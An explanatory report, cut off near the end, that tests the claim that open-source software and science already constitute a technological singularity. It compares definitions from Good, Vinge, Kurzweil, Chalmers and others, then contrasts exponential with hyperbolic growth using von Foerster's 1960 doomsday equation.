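# Whether accelerating technological progress constitutes a singularity

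## The claim that open source and science already are a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or passes so far out of human control, that life after it no longer resembles life before it. Most people who use the term place that point in the future and expect artificial intelligence to bring it about. A few writers have looked instead at current progress in open-source software and scientific publication. Programmers and scientists all over the world publish their work, other people improve it, and some of the improvements make the next round of work easier. If a singularity consists of that loop, one may already have begun. This report uses "the already-here claim" to mean the view that this distributed, networked and accelerating progress already is a singularity.

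### How open source and scientific publishing work

Programmers write software as text called source code. The copyright normally belongs to the programmer or the programmer's employer, and nobody else may copy or change the code without permission. An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance to run the program, read and modify its code, and pass on copies, with or without changes. Some licences attach conditions. The GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the modified code on the same terms.

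Open-source code is usually kept in an online repository, which holds the current version and a record of earlier changes. A stranger who wants to fix a fault copies the repository, makes the change and offers it to the project's maintainers, who accept or reject it. If they reject it, the stranger can keep developing the copy, which programmers call a fork, independently. People also build on open-source code without changing it. A new program often loads dozens of existing packages for routine jobs such as reading files or drawing charts.

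Scientists publish more slowly and formally. They submit a paper to a journal, whose editor sends it to a few other specialists. These reviewers judge whether the methods and reasoning are sound, and they usually ask for changes. This process, called peer review, can take months, so many researchers also post the manuscript on a public server before the review is over, as a preprint that colleagues can use immediately. A journal may charge its readers, and copyright protects the wording of a paper, but nobody owns findings that are not covered by a patent. Later researchers may build on them freely, and by custom they need only cite them.

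Advocates of open source emphasize its resemblance to science. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, compared proprietary software (whose owner controls copying and changes) to alchemy. He argued that an alchemist could pass his secrets to an apprentice, but the knowledge never accumulated, so it could never get better than what one person or company could understand. Scientists, he said, may need a few hundred years to work something out, but they eventually succeed because they build on each other's knowledge. Keith Curtis (2010), a former Microsoft programmer, quotes the passage at length in *Open Letter to Ray Kurzweil*.

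### Von Neumann's remark

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way. The function 1/x has one at zero because its size grows without limit as x approaches zero, and it has no value at zero.

Histories of the technological singularity usually begin with a memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society about his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam writes that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

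Ulam's account of the conversation is a single sentence. He gives no date and does not quote von Neumann directly, although he does in the previous sentence, on the possibility that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. Either man may therefore have chosen the word "singularity". When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he explained that he had written it "in haste" to meet a deadline and still had time to make changes.

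"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. In any region around such a point, however small, a function of complex numbers takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception, which is much more erratic than simply going to infinity. On the next page Ulam describes how von Neumann forecast political events from his knowledge of history, and calls the method "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, and an essential singularity is a point that no such extension can reach. Ulam may just have liked the sound of the phrase, but if he meant the two terms to fit together, his remark concerns a future to which nobody can extrapolate.

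Von Neumann's remark is about progress speeding up and seeming to head for a break, not about intelligent machines. People had noticed the acceleration long before. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that knowledge was growing geometrically and reaching a larger percentage of people every year. The claim that the singularity is already here owes at least as much to Burnham's idea as to von Neumann's.

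### How the argument arose

The futurist Jamais Cascio called for an "open singularity" on safety grounds. Bill Joy, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, had proposed top-down international control of artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) replied that secrecy would leave these technologies with the powerful, while wide access would let millions of people look for flaws and prepare defences, as open-source developers already did with software. He remarked in passing that knowledge "grows faster as it becomes more widespread", and he hoped that early successes would attract more participants and more research. But he still placed the singularity in the future, with competition between nations as the main force behind it.

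*The Open Source Singularity* (Lenarcic and Mousset, 2004) treats open source as a metaphor for postmodernist design. The argument about runaway progress appears in a blog essay with the same main title, dated 18 September 2005. *The Open Source Singularity* (2005) opens by defining a technological singularity as what happens when technology speeds up the development of technology. The writer reasons that if people can use a technology to improve that same technology, an accelerating feedback loop will eventually set in and run until the technology is "as good as it possibly can be". This loop has a ceiling, so nothing in it has to become infinite.

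The essay treats intelligence, defined as the quality of goal-directed information processing, as the most important technology. Under this definition, people share their intelligence with their tools. Writing stores information, the printing press copies it, the telegraph and telephone transmit it, and calculating machines process it. Networked computers do all of these jobs. Software is special because people use it to write more software, and the essay predicts that the largest short-term gains will come from people and computers doing this together. It claims that Ruby on Rails, then a new toolkit for building websites, would probably do more to bring a singularity closer than any ambitious artificial intelligence project.

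The case for open source rests on the freedom to modify and combine programs. Anyone may do this with open-source programs, subject to the licences, while two proprietary programs can be combined only if they have the same owner or their owners strike a deal. Open-source programs can also reach more users faster and take in improvements from more contributors. The writer concedes that proprietary software attracts more money and that for many purposes it was the best available. The writer suspects, but is unsure, that freedom to modify will matter more in the long run, partly because better tools make each new improvement easier.

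*The Open Source Singularity* concludes that an open-source singularity "may happen" before any other kind, though this is not guaranteed. The writer thinks a singularity could easily come before software surpasses human intelligence. In that case, ordinary people would be part of a superhuman intelligence, an idea close to the "global brain" of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen.

A year later Gary Flake, a technical fellow at Microsoft, made a similar claim about the internet instead of open source. He took the original idea of the singularity from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and described it as a sudden jump to nearly unlimited technological capability. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the imminent internet singularity*, Flake (2006) offers "a more modest version", in which progress keeps accelerating chiefly where people work on data and much less where they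 work on the physical world. He presented the paper at a conference on information and knowledge management in Arlington, Virginia, that November.

His argument has four parts. First, more capabilities are becoming available to more people, so today's amateur can do more than yesterday's professional. Second, participation in many parts of the internet follows a heavy-tailed power law, with a few very large participants and a great many small ones that together can have more effect than the large ones. Third, people online make new works by tagging, remixing and combining old ones, and a shared pool of material can become more useful as more people join. Fourth, online work escapes many physical constraints. Starting something costs less, collaborators are easier to find, and improvements arrive continuously, so the "clock cycle" of progress may run much faster. Together, these form a feedback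 loop in which more people add to the pool, the pool yields new value, and that value makes people more capable of adding to it.

In Flake's view, the loop was already running, but its large effects were still to come. He calls the singularity imminent in his title, but he describes most of its workings in the present tense and suggests that now may be the best moment in the history of the universe to be a computer scientist. Digital Scholarship's *Gary Flake's "Internet Singularity"*, which Charles W. Bailey, Jr. wrote after the talk was shown at another event, quotes a definition in which a tighter coupling of the online and offline worlds "will accelerate science, business, society, and self-actualization".

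The inventor Ray Kurzweil had put the singularity in 2045, but Curtis wrote to him that the world could have had all its benefits years ago if people had started projects like Wikipedia in 1991 instead of 2001, since the technology of 2001 already existed in 1991. He asked his readers to imagine 1,000 people in groups of five writing 200 encyclopedias, and then the same 1,000 writing one. He thought computer vision research resembled the first case, with more than 200 separate codebases, none of which had reached critical mass. Kurzweil answered that open source was vital but that proprietary software would persist beside it because people kept paying for it.

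In another post, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Software and the Singularity*, Curtis called 2045 "a meaningless moment in time", partly because people make computers smarter and computers make people smarter in an unbroken loop. This comes close to treating the singularity as an ongoing process rather than an event. But Curtis said in the comments that he never used the word "singularity" himself and saw progress as a series of inventions. One reader commented that the singularity had already happened without anyone noticing, referring to some chatbots that learned from the web. Curtis replied that artificial intelligence still had a long way to go.

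### The argument in four premises

Cascio, Flake, Curtis and the 2005 essayist all stop short of saying that a singularity has arrived. The statistician David Donoho has since come nearer, by applying the word to research fields that share their data and code without friction. The already-here claim takes the whole step, for open source and science together. Its argument runs like this:

1. A singularity is technology improving the means of making technology.
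2. Open-source software and scientific publication do this, since each output is a free input to the next.
3. Networks let contributors everywhere join the loop.
4. The process is accelerating.

Therefore a singularity is under way.

Premise 1 defines "singularity", so no measurement can show it to be true or false. It can still be judged by whether other people use the word that way and by what it leaves out. The definition is close to the one in the 2005 essay, but the essay required technology to *speed up* the making of technology. Premise 1 requires only that technology improve the means of making it, and premise 4 adds speed separately. The definition leaves out the break in human affairs that Ulam reported, as well as conditions found in other definitions, such as a machine more intelligent than the people who designed it.

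The other three premises are factual. Premise 2 claims that people can use each output without asking, and that the outputs improve the *means* of making technology. Bailey doubted the first claim in Flake's case, pointing to what the law professor Lawrence Lessig calls a "permission culture", in which copyright reaches so far that people need consent for much of the remixing that Flake counted on. As for the second claim, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) helps every programmer who adopts it, and a new statistical method helps every scientist who learns it, but a video game adds to the stock of software and may not help the next programmer.

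Premise 3 concerns who takes part. Counting the people with access to a repository or a journal would not establish it, because the argument depends on people contributing something that others use.

Premise 4 is ambiguous because "accelerating" can mean either that yearly additions are growing or that the percentage growth rate is rising. Suppose a public archive holds 100,000 programs and grows by 10 per cent a year. It gains 10,000 programs in the first year, 11,000 in the second and 12,100 in the third. The archive is accelerating in the first sense but not in the second, because its growth rate stays at 10 per cent.

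The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. If a singularity is just technology improving the means of making technology, and open source and publication do that, then a singularity is under way, however few people take part and however slowly it moves. Premises 3 and 4 are for readers who would hesitate to call a small or slow loop a singularity.

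## What the standard definitions of a singularity require

Premise 1 of the already-here claim defines a singularity as technology improving the means of making technology. Other writers have used the word very differently. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute collected nine meanings, a number he thought unfortunate. One of them, "self improving technology", is close to premise 1, and Sandberg names Flake as its proponent. The best-known definitions come from the statistician I. J. Good, from Vinge and from Kurzweil, and all three require more than premise 1 does.

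### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

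The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the intermediate steps of the argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). His version begins with people building a machine more intelligent than themselves. The machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second must be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

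Good's argument shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before. Even if the series never ends, no machine in it will be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. That is too little to call an explosion, so a test based on Good's idea also needs a minimum for the total improvement.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His definition of a singularity, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, requires intelligence to rise rapidly to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates the next. He admits that his argument assumes intelligence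 exists and can be compared across systems. Anyone who rejects this assumption will find the requirement meaningless.

Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one, the design of machines. To start the loop, a machine would have to surpass people at that activity but not at any other. A succession of machines, each designing the next, with human designers no longer needed, would count as evidence. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but he did not try to guess the principles they would use.

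The loop could also close in one part of the computer industry before the others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between an explosion in which AI improves only software, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also needs AI to improve chip production.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Good's definition sets no timetable for the steps after the first machine, so it allows them to take decades rather than the days people often assume. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff, according to *What are the differences between a singularity …*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

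Chalmers uses "speed explosion" for a separate idea, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer designers are programs running on the computers they improve, and that they need two years of work to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The intervals 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to four years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process before then, though perhaps only at speeds far beyond those of any human brain.

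Either explosion can happen without the other. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last on some scale, and each takes two years to design, then machines will be almost eleven times as intelligent after fifty years, even though design has not sped up. In a pure speed explosion, the same mind keeps running faster but doesn't have better ideas. Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity". He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience, and clearly doubts it.

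The distinction between speed and intelligence matters when inferring a singularity from the pace of progress. A shorter interval between inventions is evidence of faster progress, but it does not show that whoever or whatever made the inventions has become more intelligent.

### The end of human foresight

Vinge agreed with Good about the runaway but was more interested in what people could know about it in advance. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes besides a thinking computer, including networks of computers and their users.

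Vinge expected foresight to fail because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds that could do this much faster still would make the world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Science-fiction writers, who extrapolate technology for a living, had noticed the difficulty early and felt "an opaque wall across the future". Sandberg calls this meaning of "singularity" the prediction horizon.

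Vinge's test requires that people lose their foresight *because* something more intelligent than they are is driving progress. A war or a stock market crash can surprise everyone without meeting this condition. Fast progress is not enough either. Vinge thought that von Neumann had been talking about normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He expected ideas to spread ever faster and automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, but he classed both as symptoms of an approaching singularity.

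Vinge also described what would happen if there were no singularity. If engineers never managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful machines and would probably look back on the period as a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up" and progress would end.

### Change that transforms human life

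*The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only about twenty years at the pace of 2000, and that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at that pace.

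Kurzweil says that the growth rates stay finite, though the curve looks vertical to people whose minds technology has not enhanced. This makes his definition physically easier to satisfy than one that requires a literal infinity, but it leaves the date vague because he names no speed at which the singularity begins. An exponential curve grows by the same proportion in every equal interval, so the location of what he calls the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable, depends on the scale of the axes.

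The definition therefore depends mostly on its second half. Kurzweil says that for human life to be "irreversibly transformed", people would have power over their own mortality, and no distinction would remain between human and machine. In *So what is the singularity?*, a short dialogue written to explain his books, Kurzweil (2005) says that nonbiological intelligence will match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then soar past it. So his test also includes more-than-human intelligence, although he expects people to merge with it instead of being left behind.

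Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that the singularity itself would not begin for several decades. The same chapter says that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", which a supporter of the claim that the singularity is already here might quote without that timeline.

The condition in von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, is that human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". Read literally, "could not" rules out changes that people could reverse, such as most people in rich countries giving up farming. "As we know them" is a weak condition, since almost any change leaves life different from the way people knew it. A fair test would involve choosing particular affairs beforehand, such as people earning a living by working or governments controlling armies, and then checking whether they had become impossible. Since the remark describes progress as only approaching a singularity,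 acceleration is only a sign that one may be coming.

Later versions of this idea are often milder. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, as the industrial revolution did.

### Why the definitions pull apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, was annoyed by people who mixed all these ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

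The accelerating change school, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict a superhuman mind would have to be at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, which would require playing as well as it does.

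Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than any existing human would use their intelligence to become smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

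The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Under the core claims, technology might accelerate until it produced minds better than human ones, those minds might improve themselves, and the result might be very strange. Extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, conflicts with both of the other strong claims. Under the strong event horizon claim, nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, progress would leave the old curve as soon as faster minds took over. These two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. If the future after superhuman intelligence is *absolutely* unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict a rapid ascent to superintelligence.

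A writer therefore cannot simply add up the evidence for each school. Decades of smooth exponential growth, for instance, would support Kurzweil's forecasts but count somewhat against the idea that people have reached a prediction horizon.

Sandberg groups the meanings in much the same way, crediting earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and then looks at the growth models behind each one. Some of these models show that the features people associate with a singularity can occur separately. In one, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. If humans stand at 100, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, machines match humans after 45 years and then surpass them, without any acceleration. In another, industries reinvest everything they make, and the economy grows exponentially even though the technology never improves.

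He also records a meaning opposite to the usual one. If knowledge follows an S-shaped curve towards some upper limit, the singularity is the midpoint, where progress is fastest and begins to slow down. Yudkowsky objects that this is only a definition, with no reason why the midpoint should matter and no consequences that follow from it. He thinks a thesis needs premises and conclusions of its own.

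### Five features and the tests

Self-reinforcement is the most common feature. Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers all describe some product of technology that helps to make the next one better, though Ulam mentions only the speed of progress. The same four writers require more-than-human intelligence. Being unable to foresee what comes next is central for Vinge but marginal for most of the others, and Kurzweil plots his curves decades ahead. Unbounded growth is the rarest requirement. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought that progress could become infinite in a finite time, and Chalmers requires this only in a "very strict" sense of "singularity". Physical limits worry him less than they do some critics, because he thinks a process that ended at those limits would be similar enough to deserve the name.

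Nearly every account includes a break in history, but as a result of the other features. Self-reinforcement is supposed to cause the break, usually through greater-than-human intelligence.

| Definition | Necessary condition | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Machines become better than people at designing machines, and go on to design better designers | Several generations of machines, each the designer of the next, with large gains and no need for human designers |
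| Vinge's prediction horizon | Greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and people can no longer foresee events | Major advances that people can trace to such an intelligence, and informed forecasts that fail where similar ones used to succeed |
| Kurzweil's period of rapid change | Very fast change transforms human life irreversibly, as nonbiological intelligence passes human intelligence | Rates of change far above historical ones, together with lasting changes in basic facts such as ageing and death |
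| Von Neumann's remark in Ulam's account | Human affairs cannot continue in their familiar form | Activities or institutions, named beforehand, that have become impossible |
| Chalmers's strict sense | Speed and intelligence pass every finite level by a definite date | Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising as the level rises; no measurement could show the infinity itself |
| Sandberg's self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Tools that shorten the time people need to make the next tools |

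### Whether premise 1 is too loose

There is a respectable case for premise 1. Von Neumann's remark is older than Good's paper and concerns ordinary technological progress, so the requirement of a superhuman mind looks like a later addition. The main accounts also share self-reinforcement, which is easier to observe than their other features. Historians can find out whether a new tool helped people make better tools, while psychologists and computer scientists still argue about how to compare human and machine intelligence. Finally, a definition that requires superintelligence is of little use as a warning, because people who want to influence a process need a name for it before it is over.

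The problem is that the definition also covers many earlier technologies that improved the means of making technology, starting with the first stone used to shape another stone. Writing let craftsmen and scholars record methods that later generations improved. Printing put the same technical drawings and tables in front of thousands of readers, some of whom corrected them. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and drove the machinery in workshops that made parts for more engines.

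Kurzweil plots major events in biological and technological history, from the first cells through writing, the printing press and the steam engine to the personal computer, against the time to the next event. He finds that they fall close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, and he regards them as one continuous process in which each stage helps to create the next. Yet he places the singularity in the future, so even by his account this feedback loop is not sufficient for one.

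One could accept this consequence and say that the singularity began with stone tools. This is logically consistent, but the claim that the singularity is already here is meant to be informative about the age of open-source software and online science, and it would then have been just as true in 1450. Yudkowsky's complaint about the S-curve also applies, because someone who accepts only the definition has not yet learned why a singularity should matter.

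The looseness also makes disputes impossible to settle. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed Yudkowsky's three schools and concluded that "we are living in a slow rolling singularity already". Its evidence included AI's victory over professional Go players and the investment that followed. A commenter replied that there was no singularity at this point and that the conclusion was premature. Two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree in this way, because they have not agreed on what would count as a singularity.

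A worse problem is that readers may take the conclusion in a stronger sense than the premises support. Someone who hears that a singularity is under way will probably think of Good's machines or Vinge's opaque wall, and may infer that human control is about to end. Premise 1 doesn't support that inference. Even Chalmers's loose sense of the word includes both ever more rapid change and unpredictable consequences, and premise 1 requires neither.

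Restoring the 2005 essay's requirement that technology speed up its own development would improve the definition, but printing would still qualify, since it sped up the spread of techniques that people used to develop further techniques. To exclude printing, the defender would have to specify how strong this effect must be and show that no earlier technology reached that level. Premise 1 would then no longer be true merely by definition, because growth data could show that nothing has reached that level yet.

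## How acceleration differs from growth that becomes infinite

The two senses of "accelerating" in premise 4 cover three kinds of growth, and only one of them can reach an infinite value.

### Three kinds of acceleration

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and is growing at 4 per cent a year.

A quantity can grow by more each year while its percentage growth rate falls. Suppose it starts at 1 and gains 0.04 in the first year, 0.041 in the second, 0.042 in the third and so on. The total rises proportionally faster than the gains do, so the growth rate falls from 4 per cent in the first year to about 1.4 per cent in the hundredth.

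If the rate stays at 4 per cent a year, the growth is exponential and follows dx/dt = 0.04x, where x is the quantity and dx/dt is the speed at which it changes. The quantity doubles every 17.3 years, and after a century it is about 55 times its original size.

Now suppose that dx/dt = 0.04x². The percentage growth rate is dx/dt divided by x, or 0.04x, so it is 4 per cent a year when x is 1, 8 per cent when x is 2 and 16 per cent when x is 4. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 25/(25 − t), with t in years. The first doubling takes 12.5 years, the next 6.25 and the next about 3.1. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series of doublings adds up to only 25 years, at which point the formula divides by zero and x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 25 is its finite-time singularity.

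| Year | Rising additions | Constant 4 per cent | Rate that rises with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 24 | 2.24 | 2.61 | 25 |
| 25 | 2.30 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 9.95 | 54.6 | no value |

After five years the three quantities differ by only a few per cent, so somebody with a short or inaccurate series could not tell them apart.

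The hyperbolic equation squares x, but any power above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time, while a power of exactly 1 never does. If dx/dt = 0.04x^1.1 and x starts at 1, each doubling of x multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.07, so the first doubling raises it from 4 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Even so, x becomes infinite after 250 years.

A percentage growth rate can also rise once and then level off. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world's growth rate from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. An economist with data from before and after that change would see that the rate had risen, but could not infer that it would keep rising.

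### Why an exponential curve has no special point

Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the bend where exponential growth seems to shoot upwards, is an effect of how the graph is drawn. In the 4 per cent example, doubling every value gives the same curve shifted 17.3 years earlier, so stretching the vertical axis only moves the apparent bend along the time axis. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

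Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional trend forecaster whose data Kurzweil had used, drew one exponential at four vertical scales in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). The apparent knee is at about time 70 on the first graph and about time 7 on the last.

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly adds that the steep part of an exponential curve always seems to be happening about now. When someone extends the graph by ten years and redraws it, the stretch that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. People at any time during exponential growth could therefore believe they had just reached the turning point.

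A hyperbola is different. In the example above, no choice of scale can move the infinite value away from year 25.

### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

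Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in producing goods. Output then equals the level of technology, A, times the stock of machines. If people reinvest a fixed share s of output and machines do not wear out, output grows at g + sA, where g is the growth rate of technology. Suppose g is 2 per cent and sA starts at 4 per cent, so output grows at 6 per cent at first. After 35 years technology has doubled and output grows at 10 per cent, and after 70 years it grows at 18 per cent. The growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite in every year.

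Type II growth, which becomes infinite in finite time, can arise when machines also do all the research. In the simplest version, the level of technology A follows dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which is hyperbolic growth whenever φ is greater than zero. The value of φ depends on the returns to research.

Dates for the singularity can therefore mean different things. In Aghion and colleagues' reading, Vinge seems to predict a Type II explosion, while Kurzweil expects Type I. A date for a Type II explosion marks the point where the formula fails. The Type I formula has no such point, so a date for it can only mark a change to a new pattern of growth.

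The numbers of programs and papers are still finite, so neither has reached a Type II singularity. Someone who claims the singularity is already here could still argue that growth is heading towards a Type II singularity, or that a Type I explosion has begun. Either argument holds only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

### The doomsday equation

The best-tested forecast of a finite-time singularity concerns world population. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students published an article in *Science* predicting the date on which the population would approach infinity.

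*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with the usual assumption that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off along an S-shaped logistic curve. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might deal with nature more effectively and grow at a higher rate. The claim that the singularity is already here relies on much the same mechanism, in which networks let more contributors build on each other's work.

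The three searched for past estimates of world population, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because the power is so close to 1, the doubling time is always about half the time left before the singularity. In 1960 that meant about 34 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it would have been down to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

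The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, or from 2021 to 2032. The title of von Foerster's paper named a day because it was his birthday and "it was a joke", according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The forecast had some support. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. An estimate that converges on one date as data accumulate is much better evidence than a knee in the curve that moves with the observer. The formula did worse when applied to the past. As the three pointed out, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

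World population was above the formula's forecast for a while, reaching 4 billion in 1974, when the formula gives about 3.5 billion. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says that population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. For 2022, the formula gives 37 billion people, but the actual population was 8 billion.

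The growth *rate* had stopped following the formula much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk notes, while the formula required a rise from about 1.5 per cent in 1960 to about 2.9 per cent in 1993. Hart (2026) makes the same point in *News just in* using doubling times. Population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion, but under the formula the second doubling takes 23 years. The totals still looked right for more than two decades after growth stopped following the formula, partly because population had been higher than the formula predicted.

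Population growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell, not because of famine or lack of room. Women had about five children each on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, according to Hart, and yearly births have dropped from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate did halve, mostly without anyone directing it. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) points out that only China, with a fifth of the world's people, imposed nationwide birth controls, and attributes the decline to rising living standards, which gave people other things they would rather do.

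Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is a little unfair to the article, which urged people to have fewer children.

It is still unclear what von Foerster meant by his "doomsday" equation. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and could not decide whether it was a warning, a satire or a mathematical parlour trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he always appeared serious when he defended the article in *Science*. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the equation with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha says the larger point was that people cannot predict a complex system from its past, because such systems adapt and regulate themselves. Rocha was responding to a retrospective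 in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, which he thought had missed the humour.

When the predicted day came, commentators worried mostly about too little population growth rather than too much. Gibbs reported that many countries were struggling with low birth rates and ageing populations. A month earlier, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, had put world population at about 8.3 billion and called the forecast "dead wrong". Hart, whom the BBC had asked for comment the day before the predicted date, was pleased that humanity had "slowed down to merely exponential growth at last".

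### Why population and technology together give a hyperbola

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that growth rates rise with numbers. Andrey Korotayev and colleagues later derived the pattern from two more ordinary assumptions, which Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, sets out as a pair of equations:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is again population, T is the productivity of technology, and a, b and c are constants. The available technology can support bT people. In the first equation, population grows quickly while it is well below bT and stops growing when it reaches that number. In the second, technology grows at a rate proportional to both the existing technology and the number of people who might invent something.

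Neither equation produces a singularity on its own. If technology is constant, the first produces an S-curve that levels off at bT. If population is constant, the second produces exponential growth. When the equations are combined, better technology supports more people, and more people improve technology faster.

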